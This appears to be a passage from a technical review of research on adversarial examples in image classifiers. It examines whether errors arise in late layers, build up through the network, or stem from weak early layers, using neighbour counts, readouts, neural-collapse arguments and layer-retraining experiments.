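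They chose the pairs from a table of how often each attack turned each class into each other class. The counts were similar for all four attacks, so they could compare the attacks on the same pair. They plotted the neighbour ratio for three pairs per network. Each curve averages about 100 examples, so the standard error of an average ratio is at most five percentage points. That is small enough to show a complete reversal but not a slight lead for one class.

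They first plotted average distances for MNIST images under the PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks. The adversarial examples moved closer to the predicted class in the later layers, while their distance to the correct class rose slowly. Unmodified images were already closer, on average, to the class that the attack would produce than to the other incorrect classes. An untargeted attack therefore usually ends in a class that was already nearby, so the activation doesn't have to move as far as it would to reach a randomly chosen class.

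The neighbour ratio differed clearly between attacks. Under every attack, most neighbours usually belonged to the correct class in the first layers, and often in later layers too. Under the elastic-net and Carlini-Wagner attacks, the correct class often still had more neighbours near the last hidden layer. Under the pixel-changing attack, the predicted class eventually had more, but only by a small margin. PGD had the strongest effect. In the fully connected network and the CIFAR-10 network, almost all neighbours belonged to the predicted class after several layers, while in the convolutional MNIST network this reversal happened only at the end. The details varied between class pairs.

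The researchers also computed convex-hull distances for class pairs they had used for the neighbour ratio, and the results were similar. The distance to the predicted class decreased through the layers in almost all cases, and PGD changed the distances most. The change was gradual in the fully connected network but happened mostly in the last few hidden layers of the two convolutional networks.

Pócoš and colleagues concluded that some adversarial examples stay near the manifold of the correct class even at the last hidden layer. Their results for elastic-net and Carlini-Wagner attacks support this conclusion and the narrow version of the view. Their results for PGD attacks contradict the narrow version, because the activations had already moved to the wrong class before the output layer.

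The evidence on the broader version is mixed. The hull distances in both convolutional networks fit it, as does the neighbour ratio for PGD in the convolutional MNIST network. But in the CIFAR-10 network, the neighbour ratio reversed "after several layers", which seems to be earlier than the hull distances suggest. The fully connected network provides little evidence about late layers because it has only two hidden layers.

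### How an activation can be misclassified among its own class

The narrow version is possible because distances between activations in the last hidden layer depend on all 256 neurons, while the boundary between two classes depends on a single direction in that layer, the difference between the two classes' output weights.

Suppose an attack moves the activation of a cat image just across the boundary with "dog" and changes little else. Along the direction that separates the two classes, the activation is now 2 units from the nearest training cats and 1 unit from the nearest training dogs. In all the other directions together, it is still close to the cats and 3 units from the dogs. Its total distance is therefore about 2 to the cats and √(1² + 3²), or about 3.2, to the dogs. The neighbour ratio indicates "cat", although the network classifies the image as "dog".

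This error can be attributed to the output layer, because a nearest-neighbour classifier would have been right, but it also depends on the hidden layers. The output layer applies the same weights to every image, and the attack moved the activation along the one direction to which those weights are sensitive. If the hidden layers had reduced that movement enough to keep the activation short of the boundary, the same weights would have given the correct answer.

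The Carlini-Wagner attack also tends to stop just past the boundary, where the two classes may have similar numbers of neighbours. A neighbour ratio slightly above 0.5 at the last hidden layer may only mean that the activation is near the edge of both classes, so it is weaker evidence for the narrow version than a ratio close to 1.

### Readouts on a 152-layer residual network

The broader version rests mainly on an experiment that appears in two papers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan published it in August 2024 in a paper proposing a defence. In December, Fort presented the finding on its own in *Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer* (2024), a poster at the NeurIPS workshop *Scientific Methods for Understanding Neural Networks*. Both papers use a ResNet-152 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 and share an author, so they should count as one piece of evidence.

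The experiment used a linear readout at each layer and attacked the complete network with L∞ perturbations of 8/255. On unperturbed images, readout accuracy rose from layer to layer. On attacked images, it was only slightly lower at every layer except the very last, where it was much lower. The average probability of the attack's target class also stayed low until the very last layers.

The low target probability means little in the early layers, because a readout that cannot tell the ten classes apart gives each about 10% whether or not the network is under attack. The informative layers are those where the readout is accurate on unperturbed images and still classifies most attacked images correctly.

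The workshop paper's title mentions only the final layer, but the measured effect covers several layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan number the layers they attacked from 0 to 53, so they seem to have had readouts at 54 positions, probably the outputs of the 50 residual blocks and a few positions around them. A ResNet-152 has four stages of 3, 8, 36 and 3 blocks, with three convolutional layers in each block, so a wrong class that appears within the last stage can develop over up to nine convolutional layers. The CIFAR-10 network of Pócoš and colleagues has three VGG-type blocks, which usually contain two or three convolutional layers each, or roughly six to nine in total. A change confined to the "very last layers" of a ResNet-152 could therefore span as many layers as the whole of the smaller network.

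Both studies applied L∞ perturbations to CIFAR-10 images, and the average size of the PGD perturbations in the smaller network, 0.03, is close to 8/255. One study found that almost all neighbours belonged to the wrong class after several layers, while the other found that readouts stayed mostly correct until near the end. The networks' different depths could explain some of this disagreement. So could the different tests, since a readout can ignore directions that still affect a neighbour count. Running both tests on the same network and the same adversarial examples would show how much of the difference comes from the test.

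The readout predicts the correct class from an adversarial example's activation in the middle of the ResNet, but the remaining blocks compute the wrong class from that same activation, with no other information about the image. The change that causes the error must therefore already be present in the activation, even though the readout isn't sensitive to it.

The finding is still informative, because the attack could have pushed the activation towards typical activations of the target class, and a readout would probably have detected that. The attack didn't do this, so a mid-network activation can lead to the answer "tortoise" without resembling the activations of real tortoises. This is useful for detecting tampering, but it leaves open whether the last layers turn a harmless difference into an error or finish something that the earlier layers began.

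The forum post *Analysing Adversarial Attacks with Linear Probing* describes an attack on CLIP's image model, a transformer rather than a convolutional network, which was trained to match pictures with captions. The attack changed a picture of a lemon in small steps until the model classified it as a tomato. During the attack, a readout trained to detect oval shapes at layer 11 stopped detecting one. Changes in shape-related features before the output would fit the broader version better than the narrow one, but one image in a transformer is weak evidence about residual networks.

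### Attacks aimed at one layer

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also attacked the readouts directly. For each of layers 0, 10, 27, 43 and 53, they computed a pixel perturbation of up to 8/255 against that layer's readout and tested how 512 attacked images affected the readouts at all the other layers. The targeted readout failed completely each time.

Attacks on early, middle and late layers each mainly affected readouts from the same part of the network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe this as a rough three-way split and call it adversarial layer de-correlation. The workshop paper reports the same pattern, with limited effects on the layers before and after the targeted one. Both papers present this as a sign that layers make partly independent errors. Fort and Lakshminarayanan used it to build a defence that combines the readouts, but *Evaluating the Robustness of the “Ensemble Everything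 Everywhere” Defense* (2024) later disputed its robustness.

The weak effect on later layers is the surprising part, since they receive the perturbed activation as their input. A little arithmetic makes it less surprising. Define a readout's margin as its score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class, so that the readout makes an error when the margin falls below zero. Let g be the gradient of the margin, which gives the effect of a small change in each of the n pixel values. A one-step attack changes every pixel value by ε in the direction that lowers the margin. If the margin is close to linear over such small changes, the attack lowers it by

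ε · (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

Now consider a second readout with gradient g′. The same perturbation changes its margin by a sum of terms ε·g′ᵢ, each with a sign that depends on g and not on g′. If the two gradients are unrelated, positive and negative terms mostly cancel, and the typical size of the change is only

ε · √(g′₁² + g′₂² + … + g′ₙ²)

When the gradient values follow a normal distribution, the first expression is about 0.8·√n times as large as the second, or about 44 times as large for the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image. An attack that lowers its target's margin by 44 units would typically change the margin of an unrelated readout by about one unit, up or down, which is about as much as random noise of the same size would change it.

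Local effects can therefore occur even if no layer has robust features. They only require that the readouts depend on the pixels in different ways, which is true of almost any two readouts with unrelated gradients in a space of 3,072 dimensions. If the gradients of two readouts have a correlation of 0.1, an attack on one still has about a tenth of its full effect on the other, more than four times the effect of noise. Neighbouring blocks of a residual network have similar activations because of the skip connections, so their readouts probably have similar gradients. This would explain why an attack affects nearby layers more than distant ones.

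The same calculation applies to the standard attack on the complete network. Its perturbation is optimised to change the final output, so it may affect an early readout about as much as noise does. If so, correct early readouts are to be expected and are little evidence of how the early layers process the image.

The layer-specific attacks also weaken the case for using readouts to locate the error. When an attack causes the readout at layer 10 to misclassify but leaves the late readouts correct, the remaining layers still extract the correct class from layer 10's activation. A readout can therefore be wrong when the rest of the network is right, as well as the reverse, so it doesn't reliably predict what the later layers will do with an activation. The early readouts are particularly doubtful because they have millions of weights.

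Some evidence goes against the view that the error appears only in the last layers. *LAFEAT*, a paper about attacking defended networks through their hidden layers, shows the effect of an attack on the 17th convolutional layer of a normally trained, undefended WideResNet-32-10. This residual network has more channels per layer and far fewer layers than a ResNet-152. The test compared the activations of the 32 most active channels in several layers for unperturbed and adversarial pictures of aeroplanes. The attack scrambled the features across the entire network and led to incorrect outputs.

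The two studies' results may differ partly because they measured different things. Channel activations can change a great deal without affecting a linear readout, so other layers could have scrambled channels and still give correct readouts. The incorrect outputs are harder to reconcile with Fort and Lakshminarayanan's three-way split, under which an attack on a middle layer should have left the late layers mostly correct. The networks also differ in depth and width, and the attacks may have targeted the layer differently. The local pattern may not hold for every residual network, and the full set of layer-by-layer attacks would be worth repeating on a WideResNet.

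### Why tight clusters make a switch look sudden

A sudden change in the last layers is also what one would expect from neural collapse, even if the perturbation grew steadily through the whole network. Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described neural collapse in 2020. They studied what happens when training continues after a classifier already gets every training image right, and found four tendencies at the last hidden layer:

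1. The activations of each class shrink towards the mean of that class.
2. The class means move to equal distances from their common centre, with equal and maximal angles between them. This arrangement is called a simplex. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two means, measured from the centre, is −1/(C − 1), which is −1/9 for ten classes.
3. The output weights for each class line up with the mean of that class.
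4. The network's prediction becomes the class whose mean is nearest.

The fourth tendency follows from the second and third. Let h be an activation and m_c the mean of class c, both measured from the common centre. The output score for class c is then proportional to m_c·h, apart from a constant that is the same for all classes. The squared distance from h to the class mean is

‖h − m_c‖² = ‖h‖² − 2·m_c·h + ‖m_c‖²

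The first term does not depend on the class, and the last term is the same for every class because all the means have the same length. The class with the highest score is therefore the one with the nearest mean.

In a fully collapsed layer, every training activation of a class sits exactly on the class mean. When the choice is between cats and dogs, an activation that the network assigns to "dog" must therefore have only dogs among its nearest neighbours. If the last hidden layer were fully collapsed, the neighbour ratio there would be 0 for every adversarial example, whatever the attack. Pócoš and colleagues could observe neighbour ratios above 0.5 near the end of their networks only because those layers had not fully collapsed. The narrow version may thus hold for networks whose classes are loosely clustered at the last hidden layer, and become false as training pulls each class's activations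 together.

Collapse also affects how abruptly the neighbour ratio changes. Suppose the activations of a correct and a predicted class follow normal distributions along a line, with their centres a distance d apart and the same standard deviation s. With many training images and equally large classes, the neighbour ratio for an activation at a distance x from the centre of the correct class is approximately

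k_o / k ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(d·(x − d/2) / s²))

The table gives the ratio for d = 10 in a layer with loose classes (s = 5) and a layer with tight ones (s = 1):

| Distance covered towards the predicted class | Ratio with loose classes | Ratio with tight classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.23 | 0.00 |

The same movement from 40% to 60% changes the ratio from 0.60 to 0.40 in the loose layer and from 1.00 to 0.00 in the tight one. In a tight layer, a perturbation barely changes the ratio until the activation has covered about half the distance, and then the ratio falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. Readouts have the same property, because for two classes of this shape the formula also gives the probability that the best possible readout assigns to the correct class.

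In a residual network, the classes seem to become tighter from block to block. Sicong Wang, Kuo Gai and Shihua Zhang (2024), in *Progressive Feedforward Collapse of ResNet Training*, conjecture that the degree of collapse increases as an image passes through a well-trained ResNet. The trend is less regular within a block. In the last block that Frosst and colleagues followed during training, only the output became steadily less entangled. If the perturbation moves the activation a little further at each block while the classes tighten, the wrong class will seem to appear suddenly near the end.

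A measure that doesn't depend on how tight the classes are would help to separate a real jump from this effect. One option is the share of the distance between the two class means that the activation has covered at each layer:

t = (h − μ_o)·(μ_p − μ_o) / ‖μ_p − μ_o‖²

Here μ_o and μ_p are the means of the correct and the predicted class at that layer, and h is the activation. t is 0 at the mean of the correct class and 1 at the mean of the predicted class, and it has no unit, so it can be compared between layers. If the error appeared only in the last layers, t would stay near its value for the unperturbed image until then. If the error built up gradually, t would rise throughout, while the neighbour ratio stayed high. t would still be hard to interpret in early layers, because the class means there are close together and small changes in the activation produce large changes in t.

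Su, Zhang, Tsilivis and colleagues (2023) studied neural collapse under attack in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*. In networks with standard training, small adversarial perturbations destroyed the simplex at the last hidden layer and moved examples from the corner of one class to that of another. When the researchers measured the degree of collapse across layers, perturbed images still formed a reliable simplex in the earlier layers but not in the later ones.

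This agrees with the broader version, since the disruption already appears in the hidden layers before the output. The simplex that survives in the early layers is weaker evidence that the early activations are correct, because it describes class means. Images of one class can move towards different wrong classes, and these movements partly cancel in the class mean. An image could therefore be some way towards the wrong class even though its class mean had hardly moved.

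Su and colleagues also studied adversarially trained networks. These networks collapsed too, but the simplices formed by unperturbed and perturbed images were aligned, and a classifier that assigned each image to the nearest class mean was robust. Tight clusters at the end of a network therefore don't cause adversarial errors by themselves. They make the change of class look sudden when a perturbed activation moves far enough to cross from one cluster to another, which usually doesn't happen in a robustly trained network.

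## The view that the error builds up through the network

Tight clusters can make a steady drift look like a sudden switch, so a wrong class that appears only in the last layers may still result from a gradual build-up, in which one layer after another enlarges a small displacement of the activation. Papernot and McDaniel described this build-up in 2018 and attributed the enlargement to the layers' nonlinear functions. But replacing negative numbers with zero, as ReLU does, never moves two activations further apart, so in a ReLU network the enlargement has to come from the weights.

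### How much a residual block can enlarge a displacement

Let h be the original image's activation where it enters a residual block, and h + d the activation of the adversarial example at the same place, so that d is the displacement. The block returns h + f(h) for the original and h + d + f(h + d) for the adversarial example. Subtracting the first from the second gives the displacement after the block:

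d′ = d + f(h + d) − f(h)

The skip connection carries the old displacement d forward unchanged, and the rest is the change in the block's correction. The Lipschitz constant of f limits that change. It is the smallest number L for which ‖f(a) − f(b)‖ ≤ L·‖a − b‖ holds for every pair of inputs a and b. Therefore

‖d′‖ ≤ ‖d‖ + ‖f(h + d) − f(h)‖ ≤ (1 + L)·‖d‖

and the displacement grows by at most a factor of 1 + L. A ReLU after the addition doesn't raise this limit. In the few blocks that have a linear map on the skip connection, the 1 becomes the largest factor by which that map can stretch a vector. For a ReLU network without skip connections, the limit for each layer is the largest stretch of its weight matrix, also called its largest singular value, as *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) sets out.

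The limits of successive blocks multiply. If L is 0.2, each block can enlarge the displacement by a factor of up to 1.2, and the 16 blocks of a ResNet-50 can together enlarge it by up to 1.2¹⁶, or about 18. A displacement of 0.1 could then become 1.8. For a ResNet-110, which has 54 blocks, the same calculation gives almost 19,000.

These are upper limits, and actual growth can be far smaller because the change in f can point against d and partly cancel it. With L at 0.2 and ignoring ReLU, each block could also shrink the displacement to 0.8 of its length, which leaves about 3% after 16 blocks. A layer whose largest singular value is above 1 amplifies only perturbations that lie close enough to the directions it stretches, although the intrusion-detection paper states that such a layer always amplifies the perturbation.

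Even an exact measurement of how much the displacement grows would not show at which layer the class changes. The layers of a classifier also move the classes apart, and if the distance between cats and dogs grows 18-fold too, the displacement remains the same fraction of that distance. Direction also matters, since an activation can move far without getting closer to a class boundary.

The limits can only guarantee that the network's answer stays the same. *Learning to Perturb Hidden Representations for Generalizable Deep Learning* (2026) uses the Lipschitz constant K of all the computation between a given layer and the class scores. A displacement d at that layer changes the vector of scores by at most K·‖d‖, and the gap between any two scores by at most √2·K·‖d‖. If K is 18 and the correct class leads by 10, the answer can't change as long as ‖d‖ is below 0.39. Above 0.39 it may or may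 not change, and the calculation doesn't single out any layer.

### Growth measured block by block

Rothauge, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems*, measured the growth directly in two residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-56 and a ResNet-110. A block responds almost linearly to a small displacement, so d′ ≈ J·d, where the matrix J (the Jacobian) contains the sensitivity of each output to each input. For a residual block, J is the identity matrix plus the sensitivities of f, with a row of zeros wherever the final ReLU outputs zero. Its singular values σ₁, σ₂, … are the factors by which it stretches displacements along a set of perpendicular directions. If α₁, α₂, … are the components of d along those directions, then

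‖d′‖ ≈ √(α₁²σ₁² + α₂²σ₂² + …)

Most of the singular values were 1, apparently because of the skip connection. When the researchers multiplied the skip connection by another number, the most common singular value changed to that number. A smaller group of values was above 1, and this group shrank slightly with depth. Judging by the singular values alone, the late blocks should be a little less prone to enlarge a displacement than the early ones.

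They then followed ten test images through the ResNet-110, which has three stages of 18 blocks. Each image had an FGSM version that the network misclassified and a copy with random noise of the same size. In the first two stages, both displacements mostly grew, the adversarial one faster. In the third stage, the noise displacement shrank, while the adversarial one jumped towards the end.

The jump can occur even though fewer singular values exceed 1, because a displacement's growth depends on its direction. For example, if a block stretches one of 100 directions by a factor of 5 and leaves the others unchanged, a displacement with equal components along all 100 grows by a factor of √1.24, or about 1.11. A displacement entirely along the stretched direction grows by a factor of 5. Rothauge and colleagues found that the adversarial displacement lay much closer to the most stretched direction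 in the final block than in earlier blocks, but the noise displacement did not.

The noise control makes this more convincing than measuring length alone. Both displacements went through the same layers, so a change in activation scale can't explain why one jumped and the other shrank. However, the plots cover only ten images and one single-step attack, and the researchers measured how far the activations moved, not which class they were near.

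Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) also found uneven growth in a larger study, *A Few Large Shifts*. They tested two residual networks (ResNet-18 and ResNet-34) and two plain convolutional ones (VGG-11 and VGG-13) on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For each stage, they divided the squared displacement by the number of neurons, then computed how much this value grew from one stage to the next. They counted a growth factor as unusual if it was more than three standard deviations above the average for harmless changes to the image (cropping, mirroring and random noise).

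At least one factor was unusual for 87.5% of attacked images and 3.6% of harmlessly changed ones. For attacked images, the largest factor averaged 70% of the sum of all factors. Yun and colleagues interpret this as growth concentrated in a few places and call it an empirical pattern that depends on the setting.

The 70% is weaker evidence against a gradual build-up than it appears, because growth factors multiply and summing them is misleading. Suppose a network has ten transitions, nine with a factor of 1.5 and one with a factor of 30. The large one accounts for 69% of the sum, but the nine small ones together enlarge the displacement by a factor of 1.5⁹, or about 38, which is more than the large one does. The sum also doesn't correct for the scale of each layer, so a layer that outputs large numbers for every image gets a large factor with or without an attack. The comparison with harmless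 changes avoids this problem and is better evidence that some transitions respond unusually to attacks.

The growth does not always increase with depth either. *Layer-wise Regularized Adversarial Training using Layers Sustainability Analysis (LSA) framework* (2022) ranks layers by the size of the displacement relative to the unperturbed activation, and in one of its networks the second trainable layer ranked highest. In *Boosting Adversarial Robustness and Generalization with Dictionary Structure* (2025), by contrast, the relative displacement was larger in an ordinary version of a network than in a more robust one, and the gap widened in deeper layers. Depth seems to matter in most networks, but a steady rise from block to block is not typical.

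### Which classes the neighbours belong to

The measurements so far show how far an activation moves. Papernot and McDaniel also examined class, by checking the labels of each image's 75 nearest neighbours at every layer. Their networks for handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs each had three convolutional layers, with 64, 128 and 128 filters, followed by the output layer. The traffic-sign network also had a fully connected layer of 200 neurons. None of the networks had skip connections.

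They used FGSM, the basic iterative method (BIM), and the Carlini-Wagner attack with its confidence parameter at zero. BIM repeats FGSM in small steps and is close to PGD without the random start. The budget for FGSM and BIM was 0.25 for digits, 0.05 for house numbers and 0.1 for traffic signs. The table compares the accuracy of each network alone on the attacked images with that of Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, which picks the class with the most neighbours over all layers.

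| Images | Attack | Network alone | Neighbours over all layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | FGSM | 27.1% | 54.9% |
| | BIM | 0.7% | 16.8% |
| | Carlini-Wagner | 0.7% | 94.4% |
| House numbers | FGSM | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| | BIM | 4.7% | 17.9% |
| | Carlini-Wagner | 4.7% | 80.5% |
| Traffic signs | FGSM | 12.3% | 22.3% |
| | BIM | 6.5% | 13.6% |
| | Carlini-Wagner | 3.0% | 74.5% |

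Papernot and McDaniel attribute the recovered accuracy to the first layers, where the neighbours of an adversarial example often still belong to the correct class. The BIM results are more relevant to a build-up. Each digit image has 300 neighbours, 75 from each of the network's four layers. If a wrong class has the most neighbours overall, the correct class can have led it by at most 75 among the 225 neighbours from the three convolutional layers. A wrong class had the most neighbours for 83% of the BIM digits. For these digits, some of the support for the correct class must have been missing before the output layer, which doesn't fit an error that arises only there.

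Papernot and McDaniel also counted how many different labels appeared among the 75 neighbours at each layer. The number fell from the input towards the output for both clean and adversarial images, as one would expect if the layers gradually sort the images by class. In the lower layers, adversarial images had more candidate labels than clean ones. They conclude that the attack makes the early activations ambiguous and that this ambiguity later leads to the mistake.

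The number of labels is a rough measure of this. If 66 of a cat image's 75 neighbours are cats and the other nine each belong to a different class, there are ten candidate labels even though most of the neighbours are correct. If 40 are dogs and 35 are cats, most are wrong but there are only two labels. More labels in a lower layer therefore show that the perturbation disturbed that layer, but not that it moved the image towards the class the network finally predicts. Testing a copy of the image with random noise of the same size would have shown how much of the disturbance any perturbation causes. This matters most for digits, where the allowed perturbation is a quarter of the range of pixel values.

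Another experiment fits the idea that ordinary attacks depend on amplification. Papernot and McDaniel changed images so that the first layer's activation resembled that of an image from another class, which leaves the later layers with nothing to amplify. The attack fooled the neighbour method on only 19.6% of the digits, even with a larger budget of 0.3. On house numbers, the attack succeeded 70.0% of the time with a budget of 0.1, twice the budget in the table. The successful images were ambiguous to a person or had visibly turned into the wrong digit.

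The neighbour results may not carry over well to deep residual networks. Yun and colleagues used the credibility score as a baseline for their own detector on a ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-10. The score ranked a random adversarial example as more suspicious than a random ordinary image 51% of the time for PGD and about 62% of the time for FGSM and Carlini-Wagner, where chance is 50%. With a DenseNet-121 on ImageNet, the figure was between 69% and 89%. Baselines rarely get as much tuning as the new method, but 51% gives little sign that the neighbours of PGD-attacked images were unusual in the ResNet-110.

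### The panda and the diverging point

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) built software for a team that had won two adversarial attack competitions in 2017. In *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, they used it to compare images with their adversarial versions inside a ResNet-101. One of the team's experts had asked almost exactly the question that divides the first two views, which is whether a normal and an adversarial image separate at certain "diverging points" or whether the difference accumulates layer by layer.

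The software extracts a datapath, meaning the neurons and connections that are critical for a prediction. The most active neurons are not always critical. In a picture of a sheepdog with a ball, one of the most active feature maps (the outputs of a single filter across the image) responded to the ball. Liu and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of feature maps F that preserves the prediction, by minimising

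(p(x) − p(x; F))² + λ·|F|²

Here p(x) is the network's prediction for image x, p(x; F) is its prediction when only the maps in F are active in that layer, and λ sets the penalty for a larger F. An exact search would take too long, so the method gives each map a weight between 0 and 1 and replaces the network with a linear approximation around the image, which requires computing the network's gradients only once.

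The network classified 96.3% of the competition's 1,000 test images correctly in their normal form and 0.9% after the winning team's attack. An expert then selected 11 panda pictures whose adversarial versions the network classified as guenon monkeys, and compared the normal and adversarial groups by the cosine similarity of their activations along the datapath.

The similarity stayed near 1.0 from the bottom layer through a long stretch of the network, then dropped sharply at one layer and continued down to 0. At the layer of the drop, the largest difference was in a feature map that responds to black patches like a panda's ear. In a later layer, a map that responds to a panda's face failed to activate, and the same happened among the highest-level features. A map for monkey faces responded to the top right corner of the picture, where a dark strip lay between two bright ones. The pandas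 therefore seem to show a diverging point whose effects accumulated in later layers, as the failure to detect the ears led to a failure to detect the face.

However, cosine similarity barely reflects early growth. The table shows a hypothetical displacement at right angles to the original activation. The ratio of its length to the activation's starts at 2% and grows by half at every layer.

| Layers passed | Displacement relative to the activation | Cosine similarity |
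| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 1.15 | 0.66 |
| 12 | 2.59 | 0.36 |

The displacement grows more than sevenfold over the first five layers while the similarity falls by 0.01, so a long flat stretch in the similarity is compatible with constant growth in the displacement. But no single layer in this example lowers the similarity by more than about 0.15. Liu and colleagues describe a large drop at one layer, so part of that drop was probably a real jump in the displacement.

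The sample is also small, with 11 pairs that an expert picked by hand, all from one class and all ending in the same wrong class. When a second expert examined an attacked panda in VGG-16, which has no skip connections, he found no clear point where it began to resemble a beagle, the class the network gave it. The link from ear to face is an interpretation of what the feature maps respond to. Nobody restored the missing ear activation to check whether the face would reappear.

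### Clean and perturbed images on t-SNE maps

Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2024), in *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE*, used thousands of images instead of eleven. They studied two networks trained on CIFAR-10 without any defence. One, a WideResNet-28-10 with three groups of four residual blocks, had an average clean accuracy of 94.84%. The other, DENSER, a convolutional network designed by evolutionary search, has ten convolutional layers and averaged 93.68%.

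They split the test images at random ten times and attacked the correctly classified ones in each set of 5,000. The attacks were three versions of Auto-PGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with perturbations of up to 8/255 in L∞ or 0.5 in L2. Accuracy fell to nearly zero each time.

For each layer they mapped the activations to two dimensions with t-SNE, which preserves neighbourhoods better than it preserves distances, and computed the metric as follows:

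1. For each clean image, find the distance on the map to the nearest clean image of a different class.
2. Count the adversarial version as overlapping with its original if it lies closer than that.
3. Report the share of pairs that overlap.

In the WideResNet, the share was close to 1 in the first layers and dropped most sharply in the last group of blocks. It was almost zero after that group's second block under L2 perturbations, and everywhere after its first block under L∞ perturbations. In DENSER under L2 perturbations, the share began to decline late, dropped most at the last convolution, and came close to zero only at the last ReLU.

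Valentim and colleagues conclude that the differences emerge early, meaning in the layers that extract features, before those that classify. In the WideResNet, the steepest drops fall in roughly the last third of the network, which agrees quite well with the broader version of the late-error view. The paper also cites Christian Cianfarani and colleagues, who in 2022 compared clean and perturbed activations using measures of representation similarity. The similarity was typically high in early layers and, for undefended networks, close to zero at the end.

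DENSER behaved differently under L∞ perturbations. The share dropped clearly at a convolution in the middle of the network, returned to nearly 1 a few layers later, and then fell to zero. If the t-SNE maps are accurate, the network moved many perturbed images away from their originals and then brought them back, so the displacement did not steadily accumulate. The study tested one pretrained network of each design, so it's hard to tell whether this is a peculiarity of DENSER. Valentim and colleagues could not reproduce the results with retrained networks, so the pattern may depend on how a network was trained.

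The metric also counts an attacked image of a cat as not overlapping if it moves far from the original, even if it stays within the cat cluster. The high values in early layers are more informative. Classes are mixed there, so the nearest image of another class should be close to the original, and an adversarial example that stays closer than that has hardly moved.

### Why an early difference and a late error can both be true

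Most of these findings concern how far an activation moves, while the late-error view concerns which class it indicates. Suppose the centres of the cat and dog classes are 10 units apart, with the boundary halfway, and an attack moves an activation from the cat centre 0.2 units towards the dog centre and 3 units at right angles to the line between them. A detector could easily pick up the 3-unit shift. A readout that depends only on position along the line would still classify the image as a cat with high confidence, because the activation is 4.8 units from the boundary. An adversarial image can therefore have unusual neighbours in the first layers, as Papernot and McDaniel found, and still have a correct readout in the middle of the network, as Fort and Lakshminarayanan found in their ResNet-152.

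This weakens the evidence that the error itself builds up. The displacement usually grows, but the measurements by Rothauge, Yun and Liu and their colleagues all point to large jumps at a few places rather than equal growth at every layer, and the pattern in DENSER includes a reversal.

Defenders of the build-up view can answer that it never required equal growth throughout the network. In the example with nine factors of 1.5 and one of 30, removing the nine small enlargements would reduce the final displacement by a factor of 38, and removing the jump would reduce it by a factor of 30. The noise result from Rothauge and colleagues supports this answer. The late blocks shrank a random displacement of the same initial size, so the jump depended on the displacement pointing in the right direction when it reached them, and the attack and all the earlier blocks had determined that direction.

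Other evidence comes from changing networks instead of observing them. *DeepProv* (2025) compares the computations for benign and adversarial inputs and then adjusts individual layers. Adjusting a single layer raised accuracy under attack by about 55% on average, roughly 85% of the improvement from adjusting all layers, and changes to early layers could help far more than changes to the last ones. *DeepProv* attributes this to the perturbation affecting the first layers immediately and spreading from there. The largest gain came from the first layer of a malware classifier, not an image network, so it is weak evidence about convolutional networks in particular. Early repairs would also be expected to help more if the early layers were the weak part and the later ones only passed the damage on.

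## The view that the weakness lies in the early layers

*DeepProv* repaired a network and then measured whether its accuracy under attack improved. The main evidence for the third view comes from similar experiments on image networks, in which researchers retrain or replace part of a network and then attack it. These interventions test whether a layer has to change before the network can resist attacks, whereas a readout can show that the layer still indicates the correct class.

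Readout and neighbour studies follow one perturbation through one trained network, whereas intervention studies compute a new perturbation against the changed network. The result of an intervention therefore depends on the worst perturbation the attack can find within its budget.

### Retraining one side of a cut-off

Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, started from the common idea that early layers extract features and late layers draw the boundaries between classes. If badly placed boundaries caused adversarial errors, one could make an ordinary network robust by retraining only its late layers, as people already do to adapt a network to a new task. Robustness research would also become much faster, because the early activations could be computed once and reused.

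They tested VGG-11, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, and divided each network into six modules at the points where the feature maps shrink. The experiment had four steps:

1. Train the whole network, either on ordinary images or on adversarial ones.
2. Choose a cut-off between two modules and reset all the weights on one side of it.
3. Train that side on the other kind of image while the weights on the other side stay fixed.
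4. Attack the finished network with 200 steps of PGD.

On CIFAR-10, Siddiqui and Breuel generated adversarial training images using seven-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy (accuracy under attack) rose as more of the early modules received adversarial training, and levelled off after the first three. Adversarial training of the late modules alone did not make the networks robust. Conversely, when they retrained only the first two modules of an adversarially trained network on ordinary images, the network lost its robustness, while its accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

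They then moved the cut-off through a ResNet-18 one layer at a time. The first layer brought the largest gain, but no single layer was enough. The contributions added up, and the gains flattened after the first seven layers. They also trained every combination of the six modules to check whether some mixture of early and late modules did better than a single cut. None did, and the median robust accuracy dropped whenever the initial modules lacked adversarial training.

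The result is less clear on larger images. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with images 224 pixels wide, the later modules mattered more than on CIFAR-10. On the full ImageNet, where the researchers tested only a ResNet-50 with a budget of 4/255, the middle modules also had a large effect, so "early" has to include much of the middle of the network there. They suggest this is because objects in larger images cover more pixels, so a network has to combine information over a wider area, and because the first modules contain too few of the network's weights.

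Another of Siddiqui and Breuel's tests is harder to interpret. It comes from *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019), which reset individual layers of trained networks and found that many could be reset one at a time with little harm, but usually not together. In their version, resetting the early layers tended to make a network more robust. However, a network that gives every image the same class classifies about 10% of CIFAR-10 correctly under any attack, so a modest gain after damaging the network this way doesn't mean much.

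### Features that ordinary images don't produce

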